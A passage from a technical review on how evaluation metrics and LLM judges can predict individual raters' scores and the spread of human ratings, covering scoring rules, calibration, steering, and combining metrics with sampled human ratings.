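| No demographics | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| Only one past rating | 0.185 | 0.305 | 0.216 | 0.321 |

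Cutting the past ratings to one made the predictions significantly worse on all four datasets. Removing demographics made a significant difference only on irony, and that difference was small. On paraphrase, the model did much better with more of the rater's past ratings in the prompt, even though the prompt also contained the rater's identity code and the model had already trained on hundreds of ratings from each of the four raters.

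Past ratings alone weren't enough on the larger datasets. With the same past ratings in its prompt but no extra training, the same language model had an error of 0.336 on irony, worse than the baseline's 0.316. On the two small datasets, the extra training made no significant difference.

Demographics did help some other systems. Leonardelli and colleagues report that they improved McMaster's model, especially nationality and ethnicity. In jury learning, group traits reduced the error from 0.90 to 0.81 before the model was given the rater's identity. Demographics are probably a weak substitute for a person's rating history, so they help most when a model can't make good use of that history.

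In the BVCC speech data, men's and women's ratings differ by 0.10 points on average, while individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2. With groups of roughly equal size, the gap accounts for about 0.25 × 0.10² = 0.0025 of a total variance of 1.44, or less than 0.2%. Much of the rest comes from differences in quality between clips, but gender is still a very weak predictor of an individual listener's rating. Race appears to matter more for toxicity, given how poorly the standard classifier predicted Black raters' judgements.

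### Which raters are hard to predict?

A model with a low average error can still predict some people badly. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such people in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, using 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. The algorithms included simple averages, methods from recommender systems and a version of the model with one output per rater. None was an LLM that read past ratings.

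The researchers gave each rater a disagreement score, which is the average share of other raters who gave the same text a different rating. If three of the four other raters chose a different rating for a text, that text counts as 0.75 in the average. Predictions were significantly less accurate for raters with higher scores.

Lowmanstone and colleagues worry that such models may therefore serve people with unpopular opinions badly. The concern is reasonable, but careless raters also disagree with others, and nobody can predict random clicks. The disagreement score doesn't separate careless raters from those with unpopular opinions, so the result doesn't show how much of the extra error a better model could remove.

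Lowmanstone and colleagues also expected worse predictions for people who had rated fewer texts, but found no significant evidence of this. Their result may be consistent with the large benefit of past ratings in Opt-ICL, because they compared different people, and those who rate many texts may differ in other ways from those who rate few. Sorensen and Choi tested more directly whether the ratings help by changing the number in the prompt while keeping the people the same. However, their result applies to one LLM system, and the algorithms in the larger study may make less use of extra ratings.

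### Raters who are new to the metric

The main limit of this evidence is that nearly all of it concerns people whose ratings were in the training data. Every rater in the LeWiDi-2025 test sets had appeared in training, so Leonardelli and colleagues say the competition didn't test how systems handle new people. Lowmanstone and colleagues made sure each rater had at least one training rating, because some of their algorithms required it. Jury learning predicts only how people already in the dataset would judge new comments.

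The BVCC test data includes 16 new listeners alongside the 288 from training. But the UTMOS model predicts the mean listener's rating for everyone, and it is evaluated against average ratings. Using the mean listener is a sensible fallback when the average is the target, but it does not predict how a particular listener would rate a sample.

A product that adapts to its users will constantly gain new ones. A model with one output per rater cannot predict a new user's ratings without more training, and jury learning would have to rely on the user's group traits until it had learned an embedding for them. An LLM that takes past ratings as input can make predictions as soon as a person has rated a few items. Sorensen and Choi list this as a potential advantage of their system, but they could not test it in the competition.

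A simple calculation suggests how many ratings a new person might need to give. Suppose raters' severities have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the metric already gives each item's true quality. After n ratings, the best estimate of a new rater's severity is the average gap between their ratings and the items' quality, multiplied by n / (n + 4), where 4 is the noise variance divided by the severity variance (1 / 0.25). With one rating, the metric should adjust its prediction by only 20% of the average gap, because most of the gap is probably noise. With ten ratings it should adjust by 71%, and with thirty, 88%. Learning which kinds of items a person is strict about would take more ratings than this.

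A direct test would exclude some raters from training entirely, give the metric a few of their ratings and measure how well it predicts the rest. Repeating this with one, five, ten and thirty ratings would show how quickly the metric adapts, and a version with only demographics would show whether traits help before any ratings are available. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) moves towards such a test with an evaluation framework that scores models on each individual and distinguishes annotators, who supply labels, from users.

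## Does an LLM judge's own uncertainty match human disagreement?

An LLM judge's uncertainty matches human disagreement only weakly. Judges tend to be less certain about items that divide people, but their uncertainty is a poor predictor of how much people will disagree about a particular item. A close match would let designers estimate the distribution of human ratings without collecting any.

### Three ways to get a spread from one prompt

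An LLM writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible token before choosing one. When a judge is about to write its rating, an evaluator can read the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5". If these are 0.1 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5, the judge will usually answer 4, but the mean of its distribution is 4.2.

Some companies don't reveal these probabilities, so evaluators may run the same prompt many times and count the ratings. The counts depend on a setting called temperature. If the judge has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for two ratings, repeated runs will split about 70–30 at a temperature of 1, 84–16 at 0.5 and 60–40 at 2.

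Evaluators can also give the prompt to a panel of different models and count each model's answer as a vote. Answers tend to vary more across a panel than across repeated runs of one model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time across runs, while different judges agreed 76% of the time.

None of these spreads is designed to predict how people will differ. Token probabilities describe what the model is likely to write. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, a judge that gives "toxic" a probability of 100% matches the majority label but misses the disagreement of the other 40%. Repeated runs have the same problem, and changing the temperature changes their spread without adding any information about people. Models on a panel differ because companies trained them differently, and their differences needn't resemble those that human raters'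 values and experience produce.

Token probabilities are even less informative if the judge explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that the written reasoning already settles the verdict, so the probabilities only reflect that decision.

### A better average, but a weak signal of disagreement

Token probabilities are still useful for predicting which answer people prefer. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had four LLMs judge pairs of chatbot answers, in most settings by scoring them from 1 to 9. Taking the mean of the distribution was more accurate than taking the single most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons.

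The mean does better than the most likely score mostly because it breaks ties. Suppose a judge's most likely score for each of two answers is 7, with probability 0.5. The first answer has a 0.4 probability of an 8 and 0.1 of a 6, and the second has the reverse. The most likely scores tie, but the means are 7.3 and 6.7. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers one at a time without writing an explanation, 35% of pairs on one benchmark tied in this way, and the mean ranked about 69% of them correctly.

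Asking the judge for an explanation first made its distributions narrower and often made it less accurate. When GPT-4o scored single answers on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the average standard deviation fell from 0.116 to 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the judges' distributions were wider where human ratings were more spread out. On MT-Bench, the rank correlation between the judges' standard deviations and those of the human ratings was mostly between 0.14 and 0.27, but it was close to zero when Llama-3.1-8B chose between two answers directly. Results were mixed on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated five qualities of chatbot answers from 0 to 4.

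| Quality rated | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Complexity | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Verbosity | −0.01 | 0.01 |

The lack of correlation for complexity and verbosity is hard to explain. Wang and colleagues suspected that the judges became more certain as they worked through the list, but the average spread was similar for all five qualities.

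Having few human judgements per item probably lowered the MT-Bench correlations. The 961 items in this test had only about 2.6 judgements each, too few to show reliably which items divide people.

### Does reasoning help?

An evaluator can also ask the model to predict what share of people would choose each answer, which the other methods don't do. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared this method with sampling ten answers, using yes-or-no questions about hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. Asking for the share tracked human disagreement better in 95% of 120 comparisons, while sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label, which a perfect model would give all ten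 times however divided people were.

Their main question was whether reasoning helps. They tested ordinary chat models answering directly, the same models reasoning step by step, and DeepSeek-R1 models, trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. They tested each at five model sizes, with two ways of getting a distribution, and with and without examples in the prompt, for a total of 60 set-ups.

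The table covers contested items, on which between a third and a half of raters disagreed with the majority. Each number is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of people who said yes. The researchers asked the model to predict the share and gave it no examples.

| Method | Chatbot preferences | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
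| Direct answer | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek-R1 models | 0.240 | 0.222 | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped the ordinary models on every dataset. The R1 models did worse than ordinary models that reasoned, and Ni and colleagues conclude that training on checkable answers harms the prediction of disagreement. But the R1 models did better than ordinary models that answered directly on four of the five datasets, though this advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt included examples. Forcing the R1 models to reason for longer rarely made a significant difference.

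The researchers read the models' reasoning on 40 items and found a possible explanation. In 85% of cases, the R1 model focused on the rating guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model considered people's different backgrounds.

All the averages in the table are poor. Always answering 50% would give a gap of at most 0.167 on these items, because the true share is between one third and two thirds. The models weren't told that the researchers had picked contested items, and they often failed to identify them as contested.

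These models date from 2025 or earlier, but a newer one also did badly. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict the label distributions in ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item. The model's predictions were about three times as far from the raters' distributions as two random halves of the raters were from each other, yet its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100.

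### Forty answers about each emotion

Repeated sampling gave similarly weak results in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four LLMs which of 28 labels fitted each of 2,000 Reddit comments. They sampled each model 40 times per comment, ten times at each of four temperatures, and compared the answers with labels from three to five people.

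The rank correlation between the entropy of an LLM's answers and that of the human labels was only 0.20 to 0.24. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on human labels from the same dataset, reached 0.47, so the small number of human raters can't fully explain the LLMs' low scores. Some of the test comments may have been in RoBERTa's training data, though, which would exaggerate its lead.

Higher temperatures brought every LLM's distribution closer to the human one, but they didn't always help identify the contested comments. For GPT-5.4-mini, the correlation was 0.216 at a temperature of 0 and 0.209 at 1. At 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so most of the correlation there probably came from the model listing several emotions in one answer, which the prompt allowed.

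The LLMs matched human raters best on emotions that people express with obvious words. Across comments, the share of a model's answers that included gratitude correlated with the share of raters who chose it at 0.63 to 0.76. For realization, which usually has to be inferred from context, the correlation was at most 0.18.

### Thirteen models on texts that divide people

A comparison of LLMs with human coders looks more encouraging. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning, from 14 political science studies. The three researchers and 13 LLMs separately labelled 100 texts from each study using the same instructions.

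They measured disagreement between the models by 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. This is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen models disagree. In the seven studies where people agreed most overall, model disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts that all three people labelled alike and 0.250 on texts that split them. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) similarly found that models chose "unknown" more often on questions where three human raters agreed less.

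Unclear instructions seem to be part of the reason. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one study with clearer definitions and rules, agreement between the three people (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the people, but two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

These findings are consistent with the weak correlations. Nakamura and colleagues compared averages for two groups of texts, which can differ threefold even if many individual texts don't fit the pattern. With only three human labels per text, they also couldn't test whether the models matched the exact split. A 2–1 vote could easily come from a text that divides people evenly or from one on which 85% agree.

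A panel of models can rank items correctly by how much people disagree and still get the size of the disagreement wrong. Suppose people split 60–40, 70–30 and 95–5 on three comments, and the panel splits 90–10, 92–8 and 99–1. The panel puts the comments in the right order, but its minority on the first is 10%, compared with 40% among people.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Panels also contain less independent information than their size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 of ChaosNLI's MNLI items to nine LLMs from seven companies and counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority of the 100 human labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391.

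If k judges have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges on this panel are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. By the same formula, ten human labels per item were equivalent to about 5.8 independent ones.

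The panel's majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that a panel with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% if the judges' errors had been independent, even after accounting for some items being harder than others. The Dawid–Skene method, which assumes independent errors, did slightly worse than the majority vote, at 70.7%.

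Changing the wording or the temperature hardly affected the result, and step-by-step reasoning made the errors more correlated. Using only one model from each company didn't help either, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

Ambiguity explains little of the correlation between the judges' errors. Calling every minority answer an error is questionable when people are nearly evenly split, but the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

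The panel's votes were also a poor estimate of the distribution of human ratings. The rank correlation between the entropy of the panel's votes and that of the human labels was 0.30, and a shortage of raters can't explain the low figure because each item had 100 labels. The panel was least accurate on the items where people disagreed most, which are the ones for which a designer would most want the distribution. The Manhattan distance between the two distributions averaged 0.69 on the third of items with the least agreement and 0.38 on the third with the most.

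### Which items need an expert label?

Judges' uncertainty can still help decide which items experts should label when the budget is limited. Simply choosing the items on which the judge is least certain can waste labels, because a predicted 50–50 split may rest on good evidence that people are evenly divided, which more labels would only confirm. Labels are more useful when the judge predicts an even split because there is little evidence of what people think, since a few could then change the prediction a lot.

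Lail separates these cases by treating the judge's prediction as a small number of imaginary labels and adding the real labels to them. On ChaosNLI, each prediction was worth about five labels. If the judge predicts a 60–40 split, that counts as three labels to two. If ten real labels then split nine to one, the totals are twelve and three, and the new estimate is 80–20.

Now suppose that two items both have an estimate of 50–50, one with no real labels and the other with ten. One more label would move the first estimate to 58–42 but the second only to 53–47. Entropy is the same for both, so it can't tell them apart. Lail's method splits this entropy into two parts:

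total uncertainty = expected human disagreement + what one more label would reveal about the true split

Items with a large second part should get the new labels.

To check that the method separates a judge's ignorance from inherent unpredictability, Lail had GPT-5.6 Terra predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from descriptions that revealed varying amounts about how each die was weighted. The estimate of the judge's ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and only 0.08 with how unpredictable the die was. The model's stated confidence was useless as a measure of its ignorance, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description revealed nothing and 15 when it revealed almost everything.

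On ChaosNLI, Lail simulated collecting extra labels for a tenth of the items. Choosing items by the judge's epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked about as well, because the judge's predictions were about equally reliable on all items, so the items differed mainly in how many labels they had. The new labels came from ChaosNLI's ordinary raters, not from experts. Choosing by label count seems just as good until someone tests the method on items where the judge's reliability varies more.

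Nakamura and colleagues instead use disagreement to find flaws in the instructions. They recommend that people review the texts on which several LLMs disagree and clarify the instructions until further clarification no longer resolves disagreements. For this purpose, a contested text is worth an expert's time even if another label wouldn't change the estimated split.

Disagreement between models can't reveal errors they all share. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items, and on 29 of these they contradicted the human majority. People should therefore also label a small random sample. Nakamura and colleagues recommend doing this before using disagreement to choose more texts to label.

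## How can a metric be trained to predict the whole spread of ratings?

A metric can learn to predict the spread of ratings if designers train it with a proper scoring rule that scores each predicted distribution against individual ratings. For LLM judges, this works much better than relying on the judge's own uncertainty. Designers can retrain the judge, correct its output or adjust a single layer. All three methods need human ratings of similar items.

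### Three penalties for one forecast

Take a metric that forecasts how people will rate a chatbot answer from 1 to 5. It gives a probability of 0.1 to each of the ratings 1, 2 and 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.2 to a 5. Three proper scoring rules can grade this forecast against one person's rating:

- Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the metric gave to that rating.
- The Brier score adds up the squared errors over all five ratings, where the correct value is 1 for the rating the person gave and 0 for the others.
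- The ranked probability score adds up squared errors in the running totals. At each point from 1 to 4, it compares the forecast probability of a rating at or below that point with 1 if the person's rating was that low and 0 if it was higher.

The forecast's running totals are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. If the person gives a 3, the correct totals are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the ranked probability score is 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.7² + 0.2² = 0.58.

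| Person's rating | Forecast probability | Log loss | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.12 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.12 | 1.98 |

Log loss and the Brier score penalise a 1 and a 3 equally, because the metric gave them the same probability. The ranked probability score is more than three times as high for the 1, which is much further from the likely ratings. It is also higher for a 5 than for a 3, even though the metric gave a 5 twice the probability, because 30% of the forecast was at 3 or below, at least two steps away from a 5. Because it takes distance into account, the ranked probability score is a natural choice for ordered scales. Its running totals would be meaningless for labels with no order, such as entailment and contradiction.

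The choice of loss may matter less in practice than the table suggests. Lyu and colleagues trained the same LLM judges with the ranked probability score and with cross-entropy, the averaged form of log loss. Training with the ranked probability score brought the predicted distributions closer to the raters' in 39 of 42 comparisons, measured by Jensen–Shannon distance. But when they tested their main judge with the ranked probability score itself, the advantage over cross-entropy training was only 0.002.

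### Learning a distribution from single ratings

None of these rules needs the raters' distribution as an input, because the penalties for individual ratings already lead the metric towards it. For the ranked probability score, call the forecast's running total at some point on the scale F, and the share of raters at or below that point H. The average penalty over the raters is

(F − H)² + H(1 − H)

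The second part doesn't depend on the forecast, so the average penalty is lowest when F equals H. If five people give ratings of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, H is 0.6 at all four points. A forecast of 60% for 1 and 40% for 5 has an average penalty of 4 × 0.24 = 0.96, while a confident forecast of 3 has an average penalty of 2.

This works even with one rating per item. If a thousand similar comments have one rating each, with 600 rated 1 and 400 rated 5, and nothing in the text shows which comments got which rating, the best forecast for every comment is again 60–40. However, the metric mustn't memorise the ratings, which a large model can do if it trains on them for too long.

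Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained LLM judges in this way to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The judge writes a probability p that people will prefer the second answer. Its reward is 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the one available label favours that answer and 0 otherwise. If 70% of people prefer the second answer, writing 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.79, and writing 1 gives 0.70. Li and colleagues proved that a judge able to express the true share for every item maximises its expected reward only by writing that share.

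They used this method to train judges on 50,000 items with one label each. For comparison, they trained judges to reproduce the average label as text, using 5,000 items with ten labels each. For Gemma-2-9B, the average squared error in the predicted shares was 0.076 with single labels and 0.097 with ten. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it was 0.089 with single labels and, at best, 0.103 with ten.

The result favours spreading labels over more items, but the two versions also used different training methods, and either difference could explain the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the labels while playing randomly chosen personas, so the experiment shows that a judge can recover a distribution from single labels, but not that the distribution matches that of human raters.

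Single labels are also much less useful for testing than for training. Even if a metric has learned the right distribution from them, checking its prediction for any one item requires ratings from many people.

### Training a judge on the observed shares

If a dataset has several ratings per item, the designer can train the judge directly on the observed share of each rating. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen et al., NeurIPS 2025) does this by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the raters' distribution and the judge's probabilities for each possible rating. This has the same optimum as log loss on the individual ratings.

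They add a small cross-entropy penalty that uses only the majority label, because they found it made training more stable. In their preferred mix, the divergence has a weight of 0.8 and the cross-entropy penalty 0.2. This shifts the ideal prediction slightly toward the majority label. On an item that splits raters 60–40, the combined penalty is lowest when the judge predicts 68–32 (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68).

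The method also accounts for the small number of raters. Before each update, it searches near the observed shares for the distribution that the judge currently predicts worst, and trains on that distribution instead of the observed one. Suppose the raters split 60–40 and the judge predicts 80–20. With the researchers' settings, five small steps move the target to about 45–55, further from the judge's prediction. This is meant to help the judge do reasonably well on any distribution that could plausibly have produced the few ratings collected.

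The search stays within a Euclidean distance of 0.25 from the observed shares. With two labels, each share can move by up to 0.18, a little less than the standard error of 0.22 for five raters on an item with a 60–40 split.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on four datasets:

- SNLI and MNLI, with five raters per item and 10,000 items from each
- SummEval, in which experts and crowdworkers rated news summaries from 1 to 5
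- MT-Bench, in which at least one person chose between two chatbot answers or called a tie

The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence for two models, where lower is better.

| Model and training | SNLI | MNLI | SummEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 2.08 | 1.77 | 4.94 | 3.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, majority labels | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, distributions | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
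| Llama-3.1-8B, no extra training | 0.90 | 0.67 | 3.60 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, majority labels | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distributions | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Training the judges on label distributions instead of majority labels hardly changed how often they predicted the majority label. On SNLI, for instance, Qwen's accuracy was 93.0% with distributions and 92.6% with majority labels.

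Unlike the other improvements, nearly all of the improvement on MT-Bench came from the search for difficult targets, which stops the judge from becoming too certain from very few ratings. When an item has one rating, its observed distribution is the same as its majority label, so training on the distribution adds no information about that item. Without the search, Qwen's divergence on MT-Bench was 0.831, almost the same as the 0.833 with majority labels.

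SummEval's crowd ratings are also suspect. Lyu and colleagues found that in 807 of its 1,600 records the five crowd ratings were identical copies, and that the crowd's averages barely correlated with the experts'. If Chen and colleagues combined the crowd and expert ratings, their judge learned to reproduce some spread that doesn't reflect real differences of opinion.

### Correcting the judge's output

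Calibration learns a correction to the judge's probabilities without changing the judge. The simplest method, temperature scaling, uses the same kind of temperature setting that controls repeated sampling, but fits it to human labels.

Designers usually fit the temperature to majority labels. Like training on these labels, this favours confident predictions even on items where raters disagree, so the fitted temperature is too low for predicting the spread of ratings.

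In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) compared temperatures fitted to majority labels with temperatures fitted to human label distributions, using ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H, a set of images with about 51 labels each. The temperatures fitted to distributions were higher in all nine comparisons, by a factor of about 1.3 for images and between 2.2 and 3.5 for language. For BERT-large on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, using the temperature fitted to distributions reduced the Brier score from 0.318 to 0.265.

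The choice of items probably explains part of the difference for language. ChaosNLI contains items people had already disagreed on, so a temperature fitted on them would be higher than one fitted on ordinary items. On CIFAR-10H, which covers a whole test set, the Brier score improved by no more than 0.003.

Even the right temperature can't change which rating the judge considers most likely. If a lenient judge usually gives a 4 where people give a 3, temperature scaling can make it less confident in the 4 but can't move its forecast to the 3. Dirichlet calibration can, because it computes new probabilities as

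softmax(W ln q + b)

Here q is the list of the judge's probabilities, W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of adjustments, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the judge gives the ratings 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. An adjustment that multiplies the first by six gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, which rescale to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. W also lets the forecast for one rating depend on the judge's probabilities for the others. With five ratings, the method learns only 30 numbers.

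*Post-hoc Alignment of LLM-judges to Human Judgment Distribution* (Steindl et al., 2026) proposes NAPHA, a method that treats confident and uncertain forecasts differently. According to Lyu and colleagues, it sorts items into three groups by the entropy of the judge's forecast and trains a small neural network for each group. This could help if, for instance, the judge's low-entropy forecasts are far too certain but its other forecasts are roughly right.

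*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) instead fits a statistical model of how an LLM judge's ratings differ from people's. The model can recalibrate the judge's probabilities without retraining and test which features of an answer account for the differences.

### A small correction inside the judge

Like van den Burg and colleagues' mapping, calibration can't distinguish between answers that get the same output from the judge. The model may still contain information that would distinguish them.

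Lyu and colleagues use this information in Human-Residual Steering. An LLM processes text through a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Their method adds a correction to this list at one layer and lets the remaining layers run as usual:

corrected list = original list + α × (V × a)

V contains a few directions, usually eight, in which the list can move. The weights a determine how far it moves in each direction, and α scales the whole correction. For each item, a linear formula calculates a from the original list and the judge's initial scores for each rating. Training adjusts V and this formula, while the judge's parameters stay frozen.

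The researchers first checked whether such a correction could work. They used each test item's human ratings to find a change to one layer that would bring the judge's forecast close to those ratings. This reduced the average Jensen–Shannon distance for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.565 to 0.179, or to 0.241 when all items had to share eight directions. The reduction isn't very surprising, because the change only has to control between three and six rating probabilities. Predicting the right correction without seeing the item's ratings is harder.

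They then trained the method on 14 benchmarks, covering summaries, conversations, code, NLI, sentiment and moral judgements. The table gives the average distance for Qwen2.5-7B, measured as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence with natural logarithms. The maximum distance is about 0.83.

| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to distributions | 0.476 |
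| NAPHA, using probabilities | 0.449 |
| NAPHA, using log probabilities | 0.396 |
| Lookup table from the judge's rating to human ratings | 0.393 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning on distributions | 0.338 |

Human-Residual Steering outperformed every calibration method on 13 of the 14 benchmarks, and it also had a better average than those methods for the three other judges in the study. The NAPHA result may understate how well that method performs, because the researchers had to rebuild it without the original code and used token probabilities instead of having the LLM write out its forecast, as Steindl and colleagues did.

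The lookup table, which is van den Burg and colleagues' mapping, accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement, and it uses only the judge's rating, with no access to the judge's internals. On summary fluency and consistency, about 85% of expert ratings are a 5, so a method can do well just by learning that most ratings are a 5. The main comparison has no baseline that predicts the same average distribution for every item, which would show how much the methods learn beyond this.

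Predicting the distribution also improved predictions of the average rating. On the 11 benchmarks with ordered scales, the average rank correlation between the mean of the judge's predicted distribution and the mean human rating rose from 0.449 before the correction to 0.579 after it. A designer who wants both the average and the spread may therefore need only one metric.

Fine-tuning with a rebuilt version of Chen and colleagues' method did better still, with the lowest distance on 13 of the 14 benchmarks and an average correlation of 0.630 with mean ratings. But it trained 10.1 million parameters, about 88 times as many as Human-Residual Steering, which trained at most 115,000.

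Human-Residual Steering trains fewer parameters than fine-tuning, but it doesn't reduce training time to the same degree. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of chatbot answers rated for helpfulness, steering took about 189 minutes to train in full and fine-tuning took 223. On ChaosNLI, steering took more than twice as long as fine-tuning. Steering also has to run the judge's later layers twice for each new item. Fine-tuning therefore seems the better choice for a designer who needs one accurate judge, while steering is more attractive for someone who wants to keep many small, removable corrections for different criteria. When a company provides access only to the judge's output, neither method is possible, and calibration is the remaining option.

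Calibration is also competitive when few items have been rated. With 100 training items, Dirichlet calibration scored best on two of the three benchmarks that Lyu and colleagues tried, and steering scored best on the third. With 1,000 items from one of these benchmarks, fine-tuning clearly scored best.

All of the methods need ratings for the task at hand. Steering that was trained on one benchmark and tested on another had an average ranked probability score of 0.850 (lower is better), compared with 0.473 when it was trained on the benchmark it was tested on and 1.096 for the original judge.

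Corrections can also make good forecasts worse. On HelpSteer2, Lyu and colleagues took the quarter of items that the original judge had predicted best and found that the trained methods made the forecasts worse for between 71% and 84% of them. Some worsening is expected, because the best quarter will include forecasts that were accurate by luck. Still, a designer who cares about particular items should check the forecasts for those items as well as the average result.

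### Few raters, and perhaps the wrong ones

Eleven of the 14 benchmarks have only about three raters per item, so the observed shares of each rating are poor estimates of the shares in a larger pool. Suppose 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of a large pool would give an item the ratings 1 to 5. A metric that predicted exactly these shares would still have an average Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.45 from the ratings of three people chosen at random from the pool. An average of 0.35 across benchmarks may therefore leave less room for improvement than it seems. The ChaosNLI results are more reliable because each test item has 100 raters. The distance there was 0.371 for the original judge, 0.214 for Dirichlet calibration, 0.198 for steering and 0.184 for fine-tuning.

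With few raters, Jensen–Shannon distance can even give the wrong forecast a better score than the correct one. If a pool splits 60–40 and one person rates the item, the correct forecast has an expected distance of 0.45 from that rating. A forecast that puts 100% on the majority view has an expected distance of only 0.33, because it matches the rating perfectly 60% of the time. Lyu and colleagues also report proper scoring rules, which don't have this problem. Averaged over the benchmarks, the penalty was 0.989 for the original judge, 0.495 for Dirichlet calibration and 0.466 for steering.

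More ratings from the same pool won't help if the raters differ from the product's users. Dogah notes that English speakers supplied the labels in both ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H, so the results may not hold for other languages and cultures.

Suppose 20% of one group and 70% of another would call a comment toxic. If the first group makes up 80% of the rater pool and the second makes up the rest, the share of raters who would call it toxic is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%. If users are split evenly between the two groups, the share of users who would is 45%. A metric that has learned only the pool's distribution can't reweight the groups to match the users, but one that builds its distribution from predictions for individual raters can.

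### Estimating an average from a few new ratings

Even an imperfect metric can reduce the number of new ratings a researcher needs to estimate the average rating of many items. The metric scores every item, people rate a random sample, and the researcher uses the sample to correct the metric's average.

For example, suppose a metric predicts that 72% of ratings for a chatbot's answers would be favourable. On a random sample of 100 answers, it predicts 74%, but 66% of people's ratings are favourable. The metric is 8 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 72 − 8 = 64%.

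Gao and colleagues use a more flexible version to compare translation systems:

estimate = λ × (metric's average on unrated items) + average of (human score − λ × metric's score) on rated items

The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the metric. When λ is zero, the estimate is the average human score. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the metric is badly biased, because the same bias appears in both parts and cancels on average. With the best λ and many more unrated items than rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between metric and human scores. A correlation of 0.6 would save about 36% of the ratings.

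Without human ratings, an LLM judge called GEMBA produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. The combined method's intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. With few human ratings, however, the standard significance test can find too many differences. A permutation test was more reliable. It doesn't need the estimate to be normally distributed, but it assumes that the score differences are symmetric around their average.

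A predicted distribution is especially useful when a researcher wants to know what share of ratings reach some threshold, which an average doesn't show. On a scale from 0 to 4, for example, the predicted share of ratings of 3 or more is the sum of the metric's probabilities for 3 and 4.

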